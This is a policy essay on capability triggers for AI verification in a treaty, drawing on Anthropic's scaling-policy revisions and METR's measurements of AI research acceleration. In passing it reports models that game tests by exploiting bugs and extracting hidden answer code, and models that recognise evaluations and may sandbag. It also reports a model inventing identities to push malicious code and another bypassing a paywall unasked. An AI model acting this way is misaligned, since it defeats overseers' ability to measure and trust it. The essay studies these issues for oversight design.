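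Anthropic's classifier filters also had an eleven-month gap, which the company disclosed in its August 2026 risk report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic had declared the right threshold and installed the right kind of safeguard, but it took most of a year to find that the safeguard was incomplete. States that trigger stricter inspections will need a way to test whether the inspections work.

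The security half of ASL-3 achieved less. Some staff thought the standard required protection against sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had in mind a lower standard, which Anthropic probably met even without some of the controls it built. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, the company settled the question by excluding all sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covers.

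### Commitments rewritten before they applied

That exclusion was one of many revisions. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, records the company's reasons for most of them. These are the ones that matter most for anyone designing a trigger:

| Date | Earlier commitment | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model able to copy itself and survive on its own triggers stronger safeguards automatically | It triggers more testing and faster preparation |
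| October 2024 | Reassess a model after three months of further improvements | Reassess it after six months |
| March 2025 | Define the tests for each safety level by the time models reach the level below | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards go up a level |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security leaves out only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state | It leaves out all sophisticated insiders |
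| February 2026 | Pause if safeguards are not ready | Publish plans and risk reports; recommend the stronger safeguards to the whole industry |
| July 2026 | AI-driven progress counts as dramatic at twice the rate expected without AI | It must also be twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much |

Some of these changes corrected mistakes. The three-month interval, for example, forced teams to run frequent tests at the expense of better ones. Anthropic also added thresholds, including the first one for AI research in October 2024. In April 2026, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, the power to request outside reviews.

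Still, how the company handled shortfalls should worry treaty designers. Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that one round of tests had finished three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and that tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the required safety margin (Anthropic, 2026). It judged that none of this had added much risk. The new policy doubled the testing interval and dropped the fixed safety margin. Each decision is defensible, but a rival government would need a commitment that the other party could not relax after failing to meet it.

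### What version 3 changed

Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy on February 24, 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, call it the policy's most significant update yet. Under the old policy, each capability level required certain safeguards, and the company committed to pause if it could not provide them. In an early version, which PC Gamer quotes, Anthropic wrote that the safety levels implicitly require it "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fall behind.

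Version 3 splits that promise into two columns of a table. One lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do. The other lists what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations alone. In exchange, the policy adds new requirements that the company publish a risk report every three to six months, publish a roadmap of safety goals, and publicly grade itself against those goals.

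On February 10, two weeks before the announcement, Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the policy's lower threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it liked. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to publish a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals, and it published a report on that risk anyway. The requirements at higher thresholds implied a pause, and the company withdrew them before any model had triggered them. This is only one company, but its choices suggest that a trigger that leads to scrutiny is more likely to survive than one that leads to restraint.

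Karnofsky defends the change partly on grounds of feasibility. The higher levels implied protecting model weights against state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without a pause or something close to it. RAND, the research institute whose security levels the policy cites, describes its top level as currently impossible. Staff given a target they could not reach could gamble on long shots or make small improvements and hope for the best. ASL-3 had worked better because it was ambitious but achievable.

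Karnofsky also argues that the old policy distorted the measurements. Everyone knew that finding a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could badly damage the company with little visible public benefit, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. Karnofsky does not think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. Karnofsky also thinks a pause would probably not have helped, because some rivals would have treated it as an opportunity and outsiders would have seen a company raising a false alarm when the evidence was ambiguous.

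Critics reply that Anthropic broke its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely agree. Some of them conclude that safety commitments from AI companies are worthless, and many now expect Anthropic to make some effort, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans. Karnofsky answers that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might if others did not make similar commitments, but accepts that the company is responsible for giving a firmer impression. Some critics find this unconvincing because, if the policy was conditional all along, Anthropic could have said so plainly.

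Both sides have a point, and for a treaty their arguments support much the same conclusion, that someone other than the party bound by a threshold should set it and certify when it has been crossed. If the party that would face stricter requirements also does the measuring, the prospect of those requirements will influence the results. If that party can also rewrite the threshold, nobody else can rely on the threshold. Anthropic itself recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough.

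### Promises that depend on what rivals do

When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced these commitments in 2023, it suggested an exception for developers with reckless rivals, in a passage Karnofsky quotes. If a developer believed others' work posed unacceptable risks, and had exhausted other ways of preventing them, it might in some cases continue its own work. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that this work was no longer safe.

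OpenAI's April 2025 framework contains a narrower version, under which OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework says more loosely that the company's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

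Anthropic's current policy works the other way round, listing the situations in which it will hold back. They all concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained. The obligation ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
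- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it can.

The policy does not commit Anthropic to delay in the situation in between, where a competitor is close behind and careless. Anthropic may then go ahead, but if its justification depends heavily on comparing its own risk with others', its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the risk report. Anthropic may also pause voluntarily.

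Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information to tell whether either of the situations in those clauses applies. It would have to know how advanced its competitors' secret models are and how well those competitors control them, and companies do not inspect one another. A treaty with verification would supply much of this information, so promises that depend on a rival's conduct should be more workable between inspected states than between companies.

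### The threshold Anthropic declared in November 2026

Version 3 still contains a threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's models would meet it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other way to meet it is "dramatic acceleration", for which the company must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to produce further acceleration.

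Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. Suppose in a normal year developers use three times as much compute and need only a third as much for the same result. Effective compute then grows 3 × 3 = 9 times in a year. At double the rate, it grows 9 × 9 = 81 times.

The definition took several attempts. The wording of version 3.0 could have meant either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) chose the first meaning. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates very roughly that researchers would have to work about ten times as fast to keep capabilities improving at double the rate. On that estimate, a threshold of doubled productivity would have come much earlier.

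Version 3.4 then added the comparison with the fastest sustained progress seen before AI contributed much. It also required that the trend seem likely to lead to more acceleration, where previously it was enough that it "could". Both edits can only make the threshold harder to meet. They took effect on July 8, 2026, one week before the date on which the company's next risk report would assess its models.

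Anthropic says it wanted to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that the old wording might have applied even when overall progress was steady or slowing. The reason is sensible, but if one of the two states in the running example had raised *L* a week before the panel's test, the other would have assumed bad faith, whatever the reason.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw a private version, disagreed with how the company presented this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested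 that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In the private version, Anthropic acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly exceed two, but thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

The public statement was accurate if the factor was 1.97, but it was still misleading, because nobody can measure research progress to within a few hundredths. A sharp threshold encourages the party being measured to report only which side of the line it is on. If a treaty's certifying body publishes its ranges of uncertainty, as Daley recommends for disputes about evasion, a state at 1.97 cannot present itself as comfortably below two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes, however, that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

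METR published a second assessment the same day. AP (2026) reported, based on this assessment, that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read it as showing that the company had already crossed the threshold.

Five days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amendment to its IPO prospectus. According to Zinner, the company based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. The day before the declaration, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model, while the declaration was about the pace of research.

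Allowing expectations to count lets a party respond sooner. Test results show how fast research was going when a model was in development, so a party that waits for them will always be late. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders can hardly check a forecast. The prospectus does not specify the future models, the size of the expected speed-up or its date, and Anthropic kept METR from publishing material that included forecasts. A company may declare early, in good faith, that a threshold has been met on such evidence, but a rival state would have no way to tell whether the forecast was honest.

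It is also unclear what the declaration requires. The policy's plans at this threshold include ambitious security research, logging all critical AI development so that AI can search the logs for threats, and systematic tests of the models' behaviour. None of these has a deadline that starts when Anthropic meets the threshold, and Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom.

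The closest thing in Anthropic's policy to a rule that automatically tightens verification as capability grows is a requirement for outside review. If a risk report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must see a version with almost nothing removed and comment publicly. But the requirement applies to *models* that cross the capability threshold, while the company declared that its *pace* of progress had crossed it, based on models it had yet to release or perhaps even build. The policy could be read as requiring the review now or only later. Negotiators can avoid this kind of gap by defining the trigger and the response in the same terms.

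### How a treaty rule would differ

The treaty clause in the running example differs from Anthropic's policy on every point that decides whether outsiders can rely on it:

| | Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | The two-state treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the level? | The company's chief executive and safety officer propose it; its board approves it | Both states, before signing |
| Who measures? | Company staff, with outside reviewers | A joint panel |
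| Who can amend? | The same officials and board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Both states together |
| What does a breach cost? | Embarrassment, internal complaints and public criticism | The rival may suspend its own duties or leave |
| What is the response? | Mostly safeguards, with some added scrutiny | More inspection and reporting in both states |

Outside review seems to have some influence, even in its current weak form. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, and wrote that it expected the company to update the public version. But reviewers work on terms the company agrees to. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, though it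 made no redactions. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers learned METR's verdict but could not check it. A state would not accept a verdict it could not check from a panel whose decision would open the state's computing sites to foreigners.

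States face the same pressure as developers to skew the tests that show whether a capability threshold has been crossed. Having a joint panel make that decision reduces the pressure only if the panel can run the tests itself. Tightening the requirements in smaller steps also helps, because a state then loses less by admitting it has crossed a threshold.

Anthropic dropped requirements that it saw no way to meet, and states would probably drop a tier that needs equipment nobody has built. Before signing, they should therefore check that inspectors can carry out each tier, or pay to develop the missing tools.

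Karnofsky's main argument against keeping a promise to pause applies less readily to a treaty. A company that pauses alone may lose its place to less careful competitors, but a treaty step binds both signatories at once and need not slow either down. The argument is somewhat stronger if a third state outside the treaty is close behind, but even then more inspections would set a signatory back much less than a pause would.

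Scrutiny will be harder for states to accept than it was for Anthropic. METR does not build rival models, and Anthropic still withheld evidence from the public because it might "accelerate other AI developers". In the two-state treaty, some inspectors would work for the other developer's government. Governments would therefore probably be less willing than Anthropic was to replace a promise to pause with a promise to disclose.

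States would also lack one of Anthropic's internal checks. The company must show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, who can complain anonymously, and it promises not to punish those who do. An official who revealed that a government had hidden its best model from the panel could go to prison, so a treaty cannot count on insiders to report that their government has crossed a threshold.

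## Choosing the evidence of capability that sets off a step

In the running example, both states move to tier 2 when the best model in either of them scores above *L* on an agreed test. A test score is only one candidate for the capability indicator. Negotiators could also watch computing power, the pace of AI research or the number of serious incidents. Whatever they choose should meet four conditions:

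1. It tracks the danger, which here means how much a state would gain from a hidden violation.
2. It moves early enough for inspectors to get ready.
3. Someone other than the party it binds can measure it.
4. It is hard to dispute, so experts from both states would get the same number from the same data.

No known indicator meets all four. The ones that are easiest to measure tend to be the worst guides to the danger.

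### Computing power

An inspector measures training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of time they were busy and the length of the run. Developers plan most of these quantities before a run starts, so the indicator gives early warning, and two inspectors with the same records would rarely disagree by much. Outsiders without the records have to guess. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a rough guess based on the company's overall supply of compute is 10²⁷ FLOP, which is about 300 times what DeepSeek-V3 took and close to the long-run trend.

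The main weakness of a trigger level in FLOP is that training methods keep improving, and the recent acceleration at Anthropic shows how much this matters. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Such a trigger would therefore not have detected it.

Total compute stock is the processing power of all the AI chips a state holds, regardless of how they are used. Inspectors can estimate it from chip sales, power use and site visits. The research group Epoch AI publishes data on chip sales and data centres, so a rival can make a first estimate without a treaty. The stock is growing as companies build more data centres. An exact current figure for each state would have to come from its declarations.

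The stock of chips determines how quickly a cheat could finish a forbidden run. In the MIRI draft, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP. If each declared site holds 100,000 H100s, two sites would finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 56 days at that speed, and four sites would finish it in about 28. Inspectors who visit every two months would arrive too late in either case. Unlike training compute, the stock includes chips that run finished models, including models that do AI research.

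However, a state could set off a step just by building data centres to serve more customers, without having a better model. The figure also leaves out whatever the state has hidden.

### Combined test scores

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. By November 2026, two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were at the top.

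Anyone with access to a model can run the tests, so a joint panel could too. Government testers already do similar work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, had studied more than 30 advanced systems over two years by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

A single overall score can hide the ability that matters most. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Fable 5.1 overall but lower on software engineering, 164 to 167. A trigger level of 167 on the overall index would have missed Fable 5.1. If the two states mainly fear a model that can speed up AI research, software engineering is probably a better guide than mathematics. The AI Futures Project suggests focusing such an index on risky abilities like automating AI research, and including private tests, which would be harder for developers to game.

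High scores also don't guarantee useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None of them, including the two that led its index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

A higher score on the index usually means a better model, but a rise from 160 to 165 may not be the same improvement as a rise from 165 to 170. This is mainly a problem if the trigger is a rate, such as progress at double the earlier speed, because a rate depends on the distances between scores. If the trigger is a level, the panel only has to decide whether a model is above it.

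### The length of tasks AI can finish

METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long a human expert needs for each. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. A time horizon is easier to interpret than an index score, because a politician can understand what it means for AI to do a week's work.

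The figure has risen quickly. At the start of 2026, the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*), and Claude Opus 4.6 soon reached about twelve. By November, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold a year, whereas from 2019 to 2025 they doubled a little less than twice a year.

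Measurements of AI capability have become less precise as the models have improved. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". There are few very long tasks, and METR mostly estimates how long they take people. For Opus 4.6, which had nearly exhausted the older set of tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, going from the bottom of that range to the top takes about thirteen months. A state that wanted to delay inspections for a year could therefore do so while citing only figures within the margin of error.

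Cheating by models adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs in some tasks and in one case extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR found that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts. A treaty would therefore have to specify whether a task completed by cheating counts as a success, a failure or neither.

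The time horizon may also exaggerate what models can do outside the test. METR's update added open-ended tasks, including one in which models designed new evaluations for its researchers. The researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came out "borderline above the bar" on this task, while every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

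*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time-horizon charts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the real-world horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart gave horizons 33 and 41 times as long for the same models. Even if those ratios are far off, a state reluctant to accept tighter verification could agree that a model passes week-long tests but deny that it can do a week's work.

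### How much AI speeds up AI research

This indicator probably tracks the danger best, since faster research is the likeliest way for a hidden training run to prove decisive. But "speed-up" can refer to several quantities, and at Anthropic they differ widely:

- In informal polls in October 2026, staff put the effect of the best internal model on their own work at about 12 times, as Brinsa recounts.
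- The company's programmers merged about eight times as much code per day, a figure that Kwa examines.
- The company's models improved about twice as fast.

All three could be true, and Cotra explains why with a simple model. At double the normal pace, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year instead of 9-fold. If training compute still only triples, better methods must contribute a factor of 27 instead of the usual 3. Since 27 is 3³, methods have to improve three times as fast.

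Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, research output grows with the square root of each. Tripling output without more compute for experiments then takes 3² = 9 times as much effective labour. Cotra considers assumptions that give 4 to 9 times, then raises this to the rough estimate of ten to allow for new ideas getting harder to find. A treaty clause therefore has to specify which speed it means.

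Polls are the weakest of these measures. In its May review of Anthropic's survey of staff, METR objected to the sample size and to the wording and coarseness of the questions, and cited earlier research showing that well-calibrated answers are hard to get. Code output is easier to count, but Kwa has to assume how far faster coding can make up for slower parts of research, and notes that others at METR disagree. How fast models improve is closest to what a rival would worry about.

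### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic when it measured that pace. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company between August 12 and October 29, 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

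METR's access was limited. Brinsa notes that METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked to try the models nor was given the chance. Anthropic could decline requests, and midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and other research.

Most of the team judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving at around double their March 2024 to October 2025 pace on well-specified tasks, meaning tasks with results that someone can grade. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR fitted one trend to scores before October 2025 and another to scores after it, and the second slope was 1.9 times the first.

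METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the largest. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from these figures a speed-up of about 1.7 from AI alone.

| What the figure covers | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2; neither 1.3 nor 3 would be surprising |
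| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9; 95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The index with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| The part due to AI, as Lifland and colleagues calculate it | About 1.7 |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range, from 1.1 to 2.9, comes largely from different assumptions about how hard the test questions are relative to one another, which is the problem of scale again. Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR suggests that the figure across all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

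The assessment seems to be good evidence that progress accelerated, but it doesn't reliably show whether the factor was above or below two. METR's judgment also drew on material that Anthropic redacted, including estimates of progress in methods, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. This material may well strengthen the case, but nobody without access to it can confirm that.

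### What a rival state could see

Suppose the two states had set a twofold speed-up as their trigger. From the published evidence, a state that wanted inspections could cite METR's overall judgment, while a state that didn't could cite the figure of 1.4. If the clause counted only the part of the speed-up due to AI, even METR's central estimate would be below two. The states would need to agree beforehand on the tests, the models, the baseline period and the statistical method.

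They would also need scores for unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The internal models' scores rule this out. A rival that watched only product launches could therefore have missed the acceleration. METR dated unreleased models from the day they became available to most Anthropic employees, and a treaty could require testing on that day.

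The redactions create a harder problem, because the rival developer's government would sit on the panel. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as a way to protect commercially sensitive information.

However, Anthropic allowed METR to publish the trend in its index, including unreleased models. A score shows how good a model is without revealing how the developer made it. The trigger could therefore depend on the pace of improvement, whatever its cause. The panel could then do without most of the evidence Anthropic redacted, which METR needed partly to judge how much of the acceleration came from AI. A state might occasionally face stricter inspections because hiring many researchers had sped up its progress, but a hidden run would be more valuable to that state too.

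The panel would still need a right of access that its host cannot withdraw. METR needed eleven weeks to study one company that had agreed to help. Repeating that every quarter at several companies in two rival states would take a permanent staff.

### Serious incidents

An incident trigger would tighten verification after AI causes, or nearly causes, serious harm. It doesn't depend on interpreting test scores, and a public disaster could persuade governments even if they had dismissed test results. On September 30, 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted testimony to the US Senate about an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR, the testimony also covers patterns in AI agent risks across the industry.

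This indicator is a count of reports, but states have not agreed on what a serious incident is, so it has no agreed current value or trend. Bot Mutiny describes two cases that show why a definition is difficult, since a panel might call either one a warning, or neither. During a test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. In the other case, Claude bypassed a paywall to collect public vote totals that nobody had asked it to get.

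Incidents are also late evidence, since a model must already have a dangerous capability to cause one. The number recorded depends on what companies notice and report, and METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up their own misbehaviour. A treaty could let a grave incident trigger a step early, but it should not treat a year with few reported incidents as evidence of safety.

### When a model recognises the test

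The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that advanced models often recognise when someone is testing them. *Loss of Oversight*, an earlier paper from the institute by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, examined the wider problem. Drawing on 25 expert interviews, it argued that the safety of advanced AI increasingly depends on people's ability to audit models, monitor them and investigate what went wrong.

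A model's ability to recognise a test weakens tests of behaviour the most. If a panel wants to know whether a model would sabotage its owner's work, good conduct proves little when the model can tell it is being watched. Tests of ability are more reliable, because recognising a test does not enable a model to solve problems beyond its ability, but the model can still deliberately underperform. If the trigger level is 165 and a model capable of 166 underperforms by two points, the panel records 164 and both states stay in tier 1.

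High scores are therefore stronger evidence than low ones, once the panel has ruled out cheating. A treaty could count a single valid score above *L* as a crossing, but require more work before the panel certifies that no model has reached *L*. The AI Futures Project suggests training a model further on AI research tasks before testing it, which should bring out any ability it had been hiding. The panel could also compare test scores with records of the model's ordinary work. Both methods would also help against a state that deliberately submits a weak result.

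### Combining indicators

Each indicator fails at least one of the four conditions:

| Indicator | Tracks the danger | Moves early | Outsiders can measure it | Hard to dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Poorly | Yes | With site records | Yes |
| Total compute stock | Partly | Yes | Except for hidden chips | Mostly |
| Combined test scores | Partly | If unreleased models count | With access to the models | Fairly |
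| Task length | Partly | If unreleased models count | With access to the models | No, the margins are wide |
| Speed-up of AI research | Best | Only after several models | With deep access | No |
| Serious incidents | Partly | No | Only if someone reports them | No |

Using several indicators can make up for some of these failures, depending on how the treaty combines them. Suppose three independent indicators each have a 10% chance of a false alarm in any round of measurement. If any one of them can set off the step, the chance of setting it off falsely is 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. If at least two must agree, the chance falls to 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

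The majority rule looks much better until one counts the crossings it misses. Suppose each indicator also has an 80% chance of detecting a real crossing:

| Rule | False alarm | Detects a real crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 99.2% |
| At least two of three | 2.8% | 89.6% |
| All three | 0.1% | 51.2% |

The chance of a false alarm also grows with each round. With four rounds a year and independent errors in each, the "any one" rule has a 72% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year, and the "at least two" rule has an 11% chance. If the treaty has no way to step back down, a single false alarm tightens inspections permanently.

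Real indicators are not independent, so these figures overstate the reliability of the majority rule. Naam notes that some estimates of task length are extrapolations from scores on the Epoch index, and METR's main public estimate of research speed uses Anthropic's version of the same index. All three indicators could rise without a matching gain in real ability if developers have tuned their models to common tests, or could stay too low if models underperform when they detect a test.

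Suppose that a shared fault sets off all three indicators at once in 5% of rounds, and that in the other rounds their errors are independent, at a rate that keeps each indicator's total false-alarm rate at 10%. The chance of a false alarm is then 5.8% under the "at least two" rule, about double the earlier figure, and falls to 19.2% under the "any one" rule. If the indicators always erred together, both rules would give 10%, and the second and third indicators would add nothing.

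Indicators are less likely to share a fault if they draw on different kinds of evidence. An error in a software test, for example, has no effect on a count of chips. The two states could give one vote to all their test-based measures combined, one to total compute and one to serious incidents.

A weighted index avoids a sudden change when one indicator barely crosses its trigger level, but negotiators have to agree on the weights. If total compute is at 0.7 times its trigger level, the test score at 0.9 and research speed at 1.5, the average with equal weights is 1.03, and the step takes effect. With weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, the average is 0.92, and the step does not take effect, even though research speed is far above its trigger level. In this case the step would take effect if the rule required any one indicator to reach its trigger level, but not if it required at least two.

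The choice between rules depends on which error does more harm. A false alarm brings in the 90% detection goal early and exposes more secrets than necessary. A missed crossing leaves a cheater with a 50% chance of escaping detection in each round when the forbidden run has become more valuable. States that think secret progress could be decisive will prefer "any one", and states that doubt it will prefer a majority, so they will still have the disagreement that the automatic rule was meant to avoid. One compromise is to let any single indicator start preparations, such as hiring inspectors and installing equipment, but require two before stricter inspections begin.

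## Setting trigger levels early enough

Stricter verification takes months to build while AI keeps improving, so a trigger must be set below the level it guards against. In the running example, suppose both states agree that a 50% chance of catching a violation is no longer acceptable once the best model reaches a danger level *D*. If the treaty sets the trigger level *L* equal to *D*, inspectors will start hiring on the day they should already be meeting the 90% goal.

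### How far below the danger level

The gap depends on three lengths of time, all in months. Let *d* now stand for the time in which the indicator doubles, and *m* for the time measurement takes, from the day a model exists to the day the panel certifies its score. Mobilisation takes a further *s*. Between the crossing and the day tier 2 works in practice, the indicator doubles (*m* + *s*)/*d* times. If it is to be no higher than *D* by then, the trigger belongs at

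*L* = *D* / 2^((*m* + *s*)/*d*)

With *d* = 4, *m* = 3 and *s* = 9, the indicator doubles (3 + 9)/4 = 3 times, so *L* is one eighth of *D*. If the danger level is a time horizon of 160 hours, about a working month, the step has to start at 20 hours.

The formula assumes an indicator that doubles at regular intervals, but combined test scores tend to rise by a steady amount each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and finds that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year on the paper's original scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. For a twelve-month lead, a trigger on that scale should be about 0.55 units below the danger level.

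Nobody knows *D*, but rapid growth makes disagreements about it less important than they look. If one state's estimate of *D* is four times the other's, the estimates are two doublings apart, or eight months when *d* = 4.

Measurement errors can also shift the trigger date by months. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months. To allow for this, cautious negotiators could divide by a further 2.3 and set the trigger at about one eighteenth of *D*.

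Progress also comes in jumps. *Claude Mythos Preview* appeared two months after Opus 4.6. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates from Mythos Preview's index score that the time horizon doubled 2.86 times between the two releases, from about 12 hours to 87. A single release with a jump that large would use up almost the whole margin of three doublings.

### When the pace changes

If the indicator starts doubling every two months, it doubles six times in the same twelve months, and the trigger belongs at one sixty-fourth of *D*. A schedule written for the old pace then fires too late:

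| | Indicator doubles every 4 months | Indicator doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger at *D*/8 | Tier 2 is ready just as AI reaches *D* | Tier 2 is six months late, and AI is at 8*D* |
| Trigger at *D*/64 | Tier 2 is ready a year early | Tier 2 is ready just as AI reaches *D* |

The forecasts of 2026 suggest that drafters would have used the wrong *d*. Cotra calculated that the trend from 2019 to the start of the year implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by December, but by November the best models could finish tasks that take people about a working week. Lifland and colleagues published forecasts less than three months before METR's assessment of Anthropic, which implied an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of that speed-up was less than 4%.

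One remedy is to write the formula into the treaty instead of a fixed *L*. Each quarter the panel would measure the indicator's value *x* and its doubling time *d*, and calculate the months left before AI reaches the danger level, *d* × log₂(*D*/*x*). The step would take effect when that number falls to *m* + *s*. If *x* is *D*/32 and *d* is 4 months, there are 20 months left and nothing happens. If *d* then falls to 2, there are 10 months left, and the states move to tier 2 even though no new model has appeared.

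The rule therefore depends on a good estimate of *d*, and such estimates can change even when AI itself has not. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks, which cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. With a twelve-month lead, that change alone moves the trigger from about a fifth of *D* to about a seventh.

### Triggers on the rate of change

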